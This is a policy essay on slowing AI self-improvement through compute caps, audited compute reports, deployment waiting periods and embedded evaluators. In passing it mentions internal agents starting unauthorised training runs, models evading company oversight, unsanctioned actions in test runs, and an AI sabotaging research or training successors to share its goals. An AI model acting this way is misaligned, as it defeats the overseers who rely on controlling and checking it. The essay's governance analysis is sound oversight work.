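Dean and Larsen define customer use that is fed back into training as part of serving customers, but the shares add up to 100% only if it has its own row. They count it as capability compute because a lab that trains on its customers' sessions improves its next model while earning revenue. In the first column, 66% of compute therefore goes to capabilities, about the same as the two thirds that Anthropic's accounts suggest for training, research and internal use combined.

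Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a report every two weeks. At the 11-day doubling time in Davidson and Houlden's median simulation, a little more than one doubling would occur between these reports, compared with about eight between the quarterly state summaries.

Each report would also explain the method, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would describe perhaps 30 of the research projects the lab classes as unrelated to capabilities, chosen at random and weighted by compute. If 10% of the compute classed as unrelated really went to capability work, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If only 2% did, the chance would be 45% for a single report, but nearly 100% over a year of reports. Readers could still recognise such a project only if its description were honest.

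The reports need some legal force to deter labs from filing false ones. Dean and Larsen would begin by putting them in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires. The maximum fine for breaking that framework is $1 million, which Anthropic spent about every 45 minutes on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Dean and Larsen want to move the reports into financial disclosures, or put them under a regulation with serious penalties, as soon as possible. They think even a weak requirement would prompt a lot of internal checking, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure they weren't lying.

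### What counts as capability research

Dean and Larsen define capability compute broadly, as compute that has any positive effect on capabilities, even if the work also makes models safer. The main examples are experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to support any of these. They admit that they can't give a crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact line matters little as long as a lab can't get large capability gains from work that isn't counted.

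A good log makes some edge cases easy to settle. A coding agent is doing capability research when it rewrites the training code, but not when it repairs the payroll system. The log would record which jobs the agent launched, though a single session might include both tasks.

Other cases depend on what the lab does with the results. If a lab tests its models for dangerous abilities and then uses the scores to choose which version to develop further, the tests have helped to improve capabilities. Research on making models cheaper to run means that customers pay less, but it also lets the lab run more research agents on the same chips. Under the broad definition, this work would probably belong in the capped share, even if the team doing it thought only about customers.

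Safety research is the hardest case because it can also improve capabilities. Dean Ball makes this point in Hyperdimensional about interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and alignment (making models pursue the goals people intend). If a lab has to count mixed work as capability research, it can't avoid the cap by calling a project safety work. But a useful safety project with a small capability benefit must then compete with training runs for the same 15% of compute, and it may lose.

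AI Futures Project's earlier plan, *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), suggests that labs spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, and publish the code and results of that research. The auditor would check that the lab had published the work and would not have to decide whether it was really about safety. A lab that used the safety share for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors.

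Labs wouldn't want to use their best code in research they have to publish, so they might learn less from it about their most advanced models. The August plan would therefore start with a floor of about 5%, which would do little harm even if all of it went to capabilities. Auditors could allow some redactions, and the floor would rise to 25% once the plan seemed to be working. A regulator could also combine the two plans by counting mixed research against the cap unless the lab publishes it.

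### Checking the reports

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out the usual advantages of regulating compute. These apply to chips, but it is harder to tell what the chips are used for. Someone who finds a data centre can estimate how much computing it does, but can't tell from outside whether it is answering customers' questions or training a new model.

Lifland (2026) writes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor has to establish both that the compute it can see is split the way the lab reports and that the lab isn't using other compute the auditor can't see. He thinks almost every limit on AI research, short of switching the chips off, needs both checks, as does a deployment lag. Otherwise a lab could follow the rule on the machines the auditor sees and ignore it elsewhere.

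Finding unreported compute starts with an inventory of everything the lab owns or rents. On the imaginary cluster, logged workloads and idle time have to add up to 33.6 million chip-hours every two weeks, so any gap should be obvious. This check fails if the inventory is incomplete, so regulators would also have to look for undeclared sites. A lab can also benefit from compute that belongs to someone else, for example by using another company's model for its research. Under the August plan, labs would be asked not to buy data generated by other companies' AI.

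Mislabelled work is harder to catch because it doesn't require anyone to lie. Once research compute is capped, staff have a reason to label every doubtful case as something other than research. Dean and Larsen expect some mislabelling, and also list deception by executives and schemes hidden from the company's leaders. They want each report to state that the lab has not misclassified research or relied on outside compute for it.

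Dean and Larsen argue that their basic procedure isn't strong enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would put labs under heavy pressure to cheat. They estimate that extra auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under that pressure, though this figure does not come from a trial. If it means 6% of total compute, a lab that reported 15% could be using 21%, or 1.4 times its allowance. On the imaginary cluster, the difference over a year would be 7.6 × 10^25 operations, about three quarters of the threshold in the state laws.

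Labs will also worry about commercial secrets, because the auditor would need access similar to an employee's, including to code, datasets and many transcripts. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI systems for part of the audit, since the auditor can shut them down and wipe their memories afterwards. The published shares would reveal much less. A competitor that saw capability research jump from 50% to 70% of compute might guess that a large training run had started, but would learn nothing about the methods. Labs may still resist, as Anthropic did when it dropped METR's planned check of its compute split.

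Competitors might also find the reports reassuring. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* notes that a lab can now rule out extremely fast progress at a rival from a rough count of the rival's chips. Rapid software progress would take away that evidence, and a lab that assumed the worst might become less careful. A verified report of how much compute a rival used for research would restore part of that evidence, although it would not show how efficiently the rival used it.

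Earlier proposals check compute differently. Egan and Heim's count of cloud customers' chip-hours does not record what the chips were used for. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers build tools to detect internal AI agents that seriously misuse compute, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. A complete log of workloads would make such tools easier to build. Unlike those tools, which protect a company from its own agents, the auditor in Dean and Larsen's plan also protects the public from the company.

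In the August plan, the AI Futures Project relies on embedded auditors and government enforcement. It suggests that whistleblower interviews might be enough on their own if the penalties for cheating were harsh. It also recommends work on technical checks that depend less on trust. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, can certify which program ran there. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation followed a rule without revealing the computation. Both should be hard to defeat without tampering with the hardware. Countries could do that, so for an international agreement the group would add monitoring devices on the network.

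In practice, labs have tried giving outsiders access. METR worked inside Anthropic for about 11 weeks, and several companies have given it information for a report on frontier risks. This shows that a lab will let outsiders look at sensitive material under some conditions. But METR was measuring the speed of research, so its work provides little evidence of how accurately an auditor could classify millions of chip-hours.

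A more drastic idea would replace the auditor with hardware that can't train models. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a proposal from October 2026 to limit production to inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but lack some operations that training needs. The researchers behind it want to stop frontier training for perhaps ten years. Changing production wouldn't affect chips that are already installed. The AI Futures Project mentions modifying existing hardware so that it can only run models, but lists this as something still to be developed.

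### How long a cap would delay a takeoff

In the blog version of their proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability compute, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. For the lab in their example, the cap would cut capability work from 66% of compute to 15%, a 4.4-fold reduction.

The imaginary cluster could still train large models under such a cap. A run of 10^26 operations takes 29 days on the whole cluster, or 193 days on 15% of it, with nothing left under the cap for experiments or agents. If the cap applied to the average over a year, the lab could do the run on the whole cluster in 29 days and still have about 8.9 × 10^25 operations left that year for all its other research. The rule would have to specify the averaging period, because a longer one lets a lab finish big models much sooner.

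The size of the delay depends on how much a cap slows research and how long the fast period would otherwise have lasted. A forum post, *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, uses a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the slowdown from a tenfold cut in all research compute, including experiments, agents and final training runs. The median estimate is that progress becomes about 6x slower, with an 80% range of 3.5x to 8x.

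The post treats capability as a stock of effective training compute. Each day the lab adds the number of operations it uses for training, multiplied by the efficiency of its software that day. A new algorithm therefore increases what later operations add, but not what earlier ones added. Immediately after a tenfold cut in training compute, the stock grows a tenth as fast. Progress then recovers somewhat because software is still improving, so each operation adds more. Eventually capability and software grow at the same rate, slower than they would have without the cut.

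The result depends on two quantities. Let e describe how strongly research effort depends on compute, so that dividing compute by k divides effort by k^e. Let d describe how quickly new ideas become harder to find. It equals 1/r, where r is the returns to software research in the simple model of the feedback loop. Then

slowdown = k^((e + d)/(1 + d))

When ideas get harder to find very quickly, d is large and a tenfold cut in compute makes progress almost ten times slower. When d is near zero, the slowdown is only k^e. If r is 1.2, as in Davidson and Houlden's median, a 6x slowdown corresponds to an e of about 0.6, and a tenfold cut in compute reduces research effort about fourfold. This effect is milder than in formulas where halving both labour and research compute halves progress.

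The formula is not very sensitive to r, even though r determines whether a takeoff accelerates. With e at 0.6, a tenfold cut causes a slowdown of about 4.8x to 7.7x across Davidson and Houlden's range for r, from 3.6 down to 0.4. The estimate of e is weaker, because the main figure behind it comes from an AI Futures Project poll of AI researchers.

For the 4.4-fold cut in Dean and Larsen's example, the same formula gives a slowdown of about 3.2x, or 2.2x to 3.8x at the ends of the post's range. A cap gives people less extra time when the takeoff is faster. A fast period that would have taken six months would take about 19 with the cap, a delay of a little over a year, while one that would have taken two months would take about four months longer.

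*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers another way to check the size of the estimate. It finds that, within two families of open models, the length of task a model can handle rises steadily with training compute, and that the relationship is about the same in both families even though their algorithms differ. It also estimates that algorithms improve about 3.5x a year. At that rate, a lab whose training runs had shrunk 4.4-fold would need about 14 months of progress to recover the loss, and longer if the cap also slowed the search for better algorithms. Together, the two calculations make a delay of about a year look reasonable, though neither derives Larsen and Dean's figure.

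The forum post assumes that the lab cuts all three kinds of research compute in proportion and buys no more chips. A lab could reduce the damage by protecting whichever use was most valuable. But the post notes that its model leaves out improvements that require training a new AI model from scratch, which would be much slower with less compute.

The assumption of no new chips doesn't fit the leading labs, which are expanding. A 15% cap limits the share of compute that goes to capabilities, but the amount can still grow. If a lab's total compute quadrupled every year, 15% of the new total would exceed 66% of the original total after about 13 months. The lab would then be doing at least as much capabilities research as before the cap, though less than it could have done without it.

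*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on a company's total R&D compute as the first of several restrictions. A fixed cap wouldn't rise with each new data centre, and regulators could combine it with a cap on the share of compute used for R&D, with the lower limit applying. But a fixed cap has to suit companies of very different sizes, whereas a share adjusts to each one automatically.

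Larsen and Dean say a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover or deal with the other problems recursive self-improvement would cause. They want governments to use the time to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement. They also say they published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and that they are not very confident in any given detail.

### Software overhang

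Delaying large training runs would seem simpler than tracking every workload, because large runs are relatively easy to define. But Lifland objects that a delay would produce a software overhang, a stock of improvements that a lab has discovered but not yet used in a large model. Researchers and AI agents would keep finding better methods during the delay, and the next large run would include all of them at once.

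If a regulator makes a lab wait a year before training its next flagship model, and algorithmic efficiency rises 3x in that time, the next run gets the whole gain at once. The gain would be 9x if AI agents doubled the pace of software progress. Without the delay, the lab might have released two or three models over the year in smaller steps, and testers could have found problems in each one before the next arrived.

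The lab could also run experiments on the chips it had set aside for training, so a rule meant to slow progress might speed up the discovery of new methods. Lifland adds that the unused improvements could leak to other developers or be stolen by China, which could use them in training without waiting. A cap on capability compute slows discovery itself, so a lab has far fewer improvements to save up.

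But a cap creates an overhang of chips that the lab could switch back to research as soon as the rule ended. In the example, the share spent on customers grows from 19% to 51%. Switching those chips back would raise capability compute 4.4-fold, from 15% to 66%, and putting every working chip into research would raise it more than sixfold. The AI Futures Project calls this unused potential "dry tinder" and worries about it more in an international agreement, which might last for years while the stock of chips grew. In its plan for such an agreement, it suggests that each side be able to destroy the other's compute if the other cheats. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives reasons to doubt that this would work. If it took several days to detect a violation, an intelligence explosion might already be over, or the violator might have copied its model weights and research to a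 safe place.

Limiting compute could also lead labs to search harder for efficiency gains. *Cruxes for overhang*, a forum comment, argues that labs now put little effort into gains that are hard to find, because it is easier to benefit from a growing supply of compute. Some of the methods they found under a limit might also work well on a much larger scale once the limit ended.

A chip overhang seems easier to manage than a software overhang. When a cap ends, the lab advances quickly, but from a lower level of capability, and a regulator can prevent a sudden jump by raising the cap in stages. After a year-long delay that only affects training runs, the lab can use that year's discoveries in its next model, and a regulator cannot undo them.

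### The case against caps

Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, mention cures for diseases and abundant robotic labour. Ball expects AI to help design new materials and transform medicine. He also argues that hostile states may already know about the flaws AI systems are finding in software. A cap is milder than the ban he opposes, because a lab could still use agents for research within its allowance. But if he is right about medicine, even a year's delay would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

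How much benefit a cap would sacrifice depends on whether the benefits come from existing models or future ones. In Dean and Larsen's example, customers get 2.7 times as much compute as before, so more people could use today's AI. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, thinks today's models alone could transform science, medicine and the economy. The loss would mostly be the benefits that only better models can provide, which nobody can estimate well in advance.

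In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are open to moving resources away from the riskiest research, but only after AI research has crossed a threshold of serious danger. They aren't sure that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the costs, partly because governments might regulate badly. They also want to avoid rules that put cautious labs at a disadvantage or concentrate power in a few companies. A cap on the share of compute used for research does little about concentration. A lab with four times as many chips as its competitors would still have four times the research compute, and they could no longer catch up by devoting a larger share of their chips to research.

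A voluntary cap would put the first lab to adopt it at a disadvantage. Rodriguez points out that every week a company holds back, its rivals can win over its customers, investors and researchers, so none wants to go first. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protection. Larsen and Dean reply that verified reports would let rivals and the public trust a lab that said it was slowing down, which could encourage others to follow. That seems plausible for labs that would like to slow down, but a lab that wanted to take the lead could use the same reports to see how much its rivals had slowed.

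ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that if compute were limited, the United States would lose part of its lead over China but probably not all of it. It estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. Part of their progress would therefore slow down if American progress did. It also notes that each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so American labs could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than one might expect, especially as China is short of chips.

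The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped. A cap would only slow American labs, so a one-year delay should use up less than the whole lead. But the margin is small and depends on how much Chinese labs gain from following American ones, which is hard to measure. The lead could last longer if American labs kept their discoveries more secure during the slowdown.

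Some critics would rather limit what models can do than how labs use their chips. In a comment reprinted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR staff member who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, argues that compute alone is a poor measure because much of the recent speed-up in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers compare models by log-perplexity, the score OpenAI published for its own models, and use it to set shared safety standards. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki reports that striking abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared once scores fell below 0.8.

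A limit on perplexity would account for efficiency gains automatically, but thezvi objects that perplexity only measures pre-training and so misses at least half of what makes a model capable. A lab under such a limit could put its compute into reinforcement learning instead. thezvi's other objection is that the scores depend on the test data and on how a model splits text into tokens, which makes it difficult to compare companies. The August plan uses capability measurements in a supporting role, to show regulators when to change the shares of compute. This seems the better use for them while no single measure is reliable.

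The AI Futures Project's own objection to a constant share is that, in its modelling, most of the time gained comes when models are still relatively weak. It would prefer to gain that time late in a takeoff, when the risks are greater and more capable AI could help with safety research. The group thinks limits on risk would be better if governments could carry them out well. Several outside assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause a catastrophe, and each company would have to keep its estimated risk below a maximum. But those estimates depend on judgement, companies would press the assessors for favourable ones, and a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked. A limit on compute applies to every lab in the same way, and cheating is easier to prove.

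## Oversight of models used inside the company

A cap on research compute leaves the choice of model to the lab. Under Dean and Larsen's 15% limit, a lab's agents could still do research with a model that finished training the day before. Other proposals restrict which AI a lab may use for its own research, how soon, and after what checks. These limits on internal deployment (a developer's use of its own model inside the company) would apply equally to a lab that buys no new chips.

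### Why checks at release come too late

Governments have mostly checked AI models around the time of release. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), a US order of June 2026 gives the government 30 days to review a frontier model before its public release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

If a lab finishes a model on March 1, submits it for review and starts using it in its research agents the same day, the model will have done a month of research on its successor by the time the review ends on March 31. A 90-day review would protect the public from the model for longer, but it would also give the lab three months of exclusive use.

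*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them. Anthropic's three unreleased models of July to October 2026 fit that prediction. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted news article hostile to Anthropic, cites unnamed people who say that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more capable than any they have released.

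Internal use also creates a security problem. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues point out that research agents have the same access as a trusted employee to a lab's code, data and models. Someone who compromised one of these agents could subtly influence the systems it helps to build. Tests of the finished product might miss this tampering, because it would have happened earlier, in a tool that customers never use.

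RAND also found that no lab has disclosed a system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. But labs do not systematically report how much of their research is automated, how much compute goes to experiments directed by AI, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI's ideas. Fist and colleagues propose that companies publish the extent of automation, their policies for managing its risks, and any incidents it causes. With that information, officials could at least tell when internal use had become important enough to regulate.

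### Internal use in current law

California's SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to explain how the company reviews risks and safeguards before it releases a frontier model or decides to "use it extensively internally". The framework must also cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight. The state also receives quarterly summaries of these risks.

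These duties apply before any customer sees the model, which is an advantage over release rules. But SB 53 does not define "extensively", and the state gets a summary of the company's assessment with no right to do its own. If a lab replaces its best model every 120 days, a quarterly summary may not reach the state until the model has been in use for 90 of them. The state can seek fines but cannot order the company to stop using a model for research.

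In Europe, the main document on this point is the code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model before they put it on the European market. The report must describe how the developer has used the model, including to build or check other models, but it is due at release, after that internal research has happened. Signatories also plan lighter evaluations at set points during development, which could catch a problem sooner.

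The AI Act is harder to apply to a model used only inside the lab, because most of the Act's duties concern models that a provider puts on the European market. The Commission can tell a provider to withdraw a model from that market, but researchers in San Francisco could go on using it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence adds commitments but no legal duty. President Trump and the heads of six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises controls on its models, an internal team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from all of them.

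The accord, as reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits companies to prevent their models from hacking into other systems and to monitor the models "during training and deployment". That monitoring includes time before release. But if a company defined "deployment" as SB 53 does, as release to third parties, it could leave out the months when only its own staff use a finished model. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

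### Amodei's five principles

The most detailed recent outline of a federal law comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. On November 30, 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation based on five principles:

1. Risk assessment requirements
2. Testing and auditing
3. Embedded evaluators
4. Speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without people
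5. Pacing the frontier of AI

WPXI reports that, under the fifth principle, the law would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Amodei would let states go further than the federal law in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm.

Anthropic already assesses risk before it trains a more powerful model, with a sign-off from its Responsible Scaling Officer, and Amodei wants every frontier lab to do such an assessment. This assessment comes before any use of the model, internal or public. But the model does not exist yet, so the lab has to predict its abilities from smaller models and earlier trends. The lab would therefore need a second assessment when training ends, before it uses the model for research.

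thezvi supports independent audits of these assessments but doubts that a law could specify a report that a company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, for its own decisions. An auditor can notice that a company is ignoring the spirit of the exercise, but noticing changes little if the auditor can't reject the report.

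The same weakness affects testing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) comments on a proposed federal framework that would require frontier models to be evaluated before release by CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI testing. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline the developer could go ahead anyway. The requirement would matter only as long as CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model.

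Amodei wants government agencies, or outside testers they license, to have the power to stop a release. Anthropic has lobbied for a narrower power. The blog Tech Trenches describes a draft bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A model that doubled the speed of AI research would be very unlikely to meet that test, because the harm would come later, from a successor, and the department would struggle to show that it was imminent.

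A power to block a model's release does not cover its use in research inside the lab. The regulator would also need the power to make a lab withdraw a model from its own researchers and agents, and a way to confirm that the lab had done so. Withdrawing a model is technically simple, since the lab controls the servers that run it. The AI Futures Project suggests that each company name a person in advance who can withdraw an internal model that looks too risky. Companies have also held models back without a law requiring it. Anthropic postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

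### Evaluators inside the lab

An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside a lab with access like an employee's. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company host a team of them. The team would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the processes used to train them. Amodei compares this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

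An evaluator in the building could see which model the research agents are using this week, while a state official has to wait for the next summary. The evaluator could also ask the engineers why the company had changed a training method. Unlike a bank supervisor, who works for an authority that can punish the bank, an outside team at an AI lab has had to negotiate its access with the company it assesses.

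Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and OpenAI soon did the same. thezvi calls these commitments excellent but says they have not entirely held up in practice. He thinks letting evaluators in is useful, but that the labs are not giving them an employee's full access because they have intellectual property to protect. Anthropic's redactions of METR's November report support his view. A law could give evaluators a fixed right of access and a government office to report to, without requiring the lab to publish the evaluators' findings.

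More evaluators also mean more people who could leak or steal a model. Each team would be much smaller than a lab's own staff, and the agents already have similar access, so the added risk is probably modest.

### The waiting period

Amodei's speed limit is a deployment lag, or required wait, between finishing a model and using it to build the next one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for capabilities research on future models. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

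The wait gives people time to test the model before it influences its successors. Rarer problems take longer to find. Britain's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in late July, according to Freedom Bunker. If a model misbehaves in 8% of runs, testers have about a 92% chance of seeing at least one case in 30 runs. If it misbehaves once in a thousand runs, they need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance.

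Testers can do many short runs at once, so 14 days may be enough for short tests. But some problems may appear only when an agent has worked for weeks or when many agents work together. A 14-day wait is too short for a month-long test, while a 60-day wait allows two in a row.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was not good enough. Meanwhile, the company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems and moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to alignment and security.

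Postponing a training run builds up a software overhang. During a six-week delay, algorithmic efficiency rises by about 13% if the annual rate is 3x, or about 23% if it is 6x. A deployment lag lets the next training run start on time, but the people and agents preparing that run can't use the newest model in the meantime.

### How much a lag slows research

Suppose a lab finishes a new model every 120 days. If all its research stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12%, to 134 days. A 60-day wait would lengthen it by 50%, and a 90-day wait by 75%.

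While a lab waits to use a new model, it can continue its research with the previous one. If research goes g times as fast with the new model, the lab gets as much done during a wait of L days as it would in L/g days with the new model, so the wait lengthens the cycle by L × (1 − 1/g) days. If g is 1.25, a 60-day wait adds 12 days to the cycle.

The table assumes that each model takes more work to build than the last, just enough to keep the cycle at 120 days if there is no wait. The last row uses a nine-month wait, the AI Futures Project's best guess at a suitable lag.

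| Wait | Research stops | New model 2x as fast | New model 1.25x as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 134 days (+12%) | 127 days (+6%) | 123 days (+2%) |
| 60 days | 180 days (+50%) | 150 days (+25%) | 132 days (+10%) |
| 90 days | 210 days (+75%) | 165 days (+38%) | 138 days (+15%) |
| 270 days | 390 days (+225%) | 250 days (+108%) | 170 days (+42%) |

The formula does not apply to the last row, because the wait is longer than the cycle. In that case the lab is always at least one model behind, and it is two behind for part of each cycle.

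For now, the right-hand column is probably more accurate. If the pace of research at Anthropic has doubled in about a year, as METR estimates, and the company finishes three generations of models a year, each generation makes research about 1.26 times as fast. Anthropic's 14-day wait would then delay its research by about three days per generation. The wait does more to test whether the procedure works than to slow research.

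Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. They found that a 60-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because research continues during the wait with an AI model that is only slightly behind. In the simple example, 60-day waits add up to a similar delay after about four generations if each new model doubles the speed of research, or after ten or eleven if each makes research 1.25 times as fast.

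Amodei hopes that pacing could provide "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not. In their simulation, a 60-day wait produces 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting. At that rate, a year's delay would take a wait of about 174 days, nearly twice the upper end of Amodei's range. The wait needed may be even longer, because a 14-day wait produces 2.6 days of delay per day, which suggests that the returns fall as the wait gets longer. All of this depends on a takeoff model whose main inputs are uncertain.

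A fixed wait has a larger effect when research is faster. Suppose AI has shortened the cycle to 30 days and each model still doubles the speed of research. A 60-day wait would keep the lab always a full generation behind and double the cycle to 60 days, whereas the same wait adds only 25% to a 120-day cycle. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage, since a lag does little if progress is slow and a lot if progress becomes dangerous. People who doubt a takeoff will happen would therefore lose little by agreeing to the rule. A cap on the share of compute, by contrast, has a smaller effect when research is faster.

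A long lag could also reverse the usual order of deployment. A lab that had to wait nine months before using a model for research would probably sell it to customers first, so the public would see new abilities before the lab used them to develop the next generation. The AI Futures Project adds that a lag delays the point at which an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals.

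But if customers get the model first, rival labs get it too. Anthropic's rule covers only Anthropic's models, so a competitor could still use a newly released one for its own research. The AI Futures Project's version avoids this by covering any AI that a lab uses for research, whoever trained it. The AI Futures Project also mentions a rule based on a capability score instead of a date, which would cover a very strong model no matter when the lab trained it. That rule would have the same measurement problems as a limit on perplexity.

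### Starting the clock

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the company had kept to its schedule. The original November date for pretraining appears only in Anthropic's documents, and only Anthropic will see when it starts. Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay, because the company also disclosed one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The 14 days have no such support, and the blog notes that the essay does not mention anyone who checks them, logs which jobs used the new model, or publishes the log.

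A lab could also argue about when a model is finished. Labs save a model's weights many times during training, and each saved version, called a checkpoint, can do some work. If the clock started only when the lab declared the model complete, the lab's agents could use an earlier checkpoint for research before then.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, offers an answer to both problems. The lab would compute a hash of each checkpoint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, and file it with an auditor. Nobody in the lab could use that checkpoint for anything except safety testing until a set number of days after the filing. The wait would start at about 10 days and might rise to 90.

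The lab can't backdate a filing, because the auditor records when the hash arrives, and filing late only lengthens the lab's own wait. The auditor doesn't see the weights, so the filing reveals no secrets. A lab could file a checkpoint every week and keep training while it waits. With a 60-day wait, its researchers would always work with a model at least 60 days old.

Under annawang's plan, the rule covers a whole family of models, but only once one of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. If a lab claims that a family isn't covered and later finds that it is, the lab faces a penalty. In an emergency, such as when a harmful model is already causing damage and a new one could counter it, the auditor could release a single named checkpoint for that purpose. A public body would then confirm or reverse the decision.

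annawang considered blocking the training of the next checkpoint as well, but decided against it. Labs would then save fewer checkpoints for testers to examine, and they would store up better methods during the wait.

The hash shows when a checkpoint existed, but not whether someone used it too early. To check that, an auditor needs the workload records that Dean and Larsen propose, with the model each job used. An embedded evaluator could compare these records with what staff say they are using. None of this requires new technology, but Anthropic has not announced any of it for its 14-day rule.

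### What counts as safety work

The rule exempts safety work for good reason. Testers have to run the new model to find its faults, and a lab may want its best model to look for security holes or watch over other AI systems. Banning these uses would make the wait less useful.

Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety. If the new model found a fault in the training code that had also made an earlier model dishonest, fixing it would make the next model safer and probably better at everything else. A company that counted such fixes as safety work could do a good deal of capability work in 14 days without lying to anyone.

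According to Tech Trenches, Amodei's essay mentions that an evaluator could judge where the line falls between the two kinds of work. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to tell whether a model is helping with AI research. It would prefer to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to get around. Another option is to allow safety research only under the group's publication rule.

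annawang's rule is stricter than Anthropic's, because it allows only safety testing of the new checkpoint, and no other use of it for safety research. Testing is much easier to recognise in a log. The cost is that safety researchers have to use an older model for 10 to 90 days, which seems acceptable while each generation is only modestly better than the last.

### Regulators and rivals

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks the regulator would be the plan's single point of failure, since Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also expects established labs, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules in their own favour. Tech Trenches adds that a company that has just raised $81 billion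 can afford testing, an evaluator and a delay far more easily than a lab trying to catch up.

The risk that a regulator misuses its power varies between the tools. A fixed wait of 60 days is the same for every covered lab and leaves officials little to decide, so it is hard to use against a company they dislike. Blocking a model above a capability threshold requires judgement every time, as does extending the wait. Congress could limit this discretion by capping the number of extensions and requiring the agency to give reasons that a court can review.

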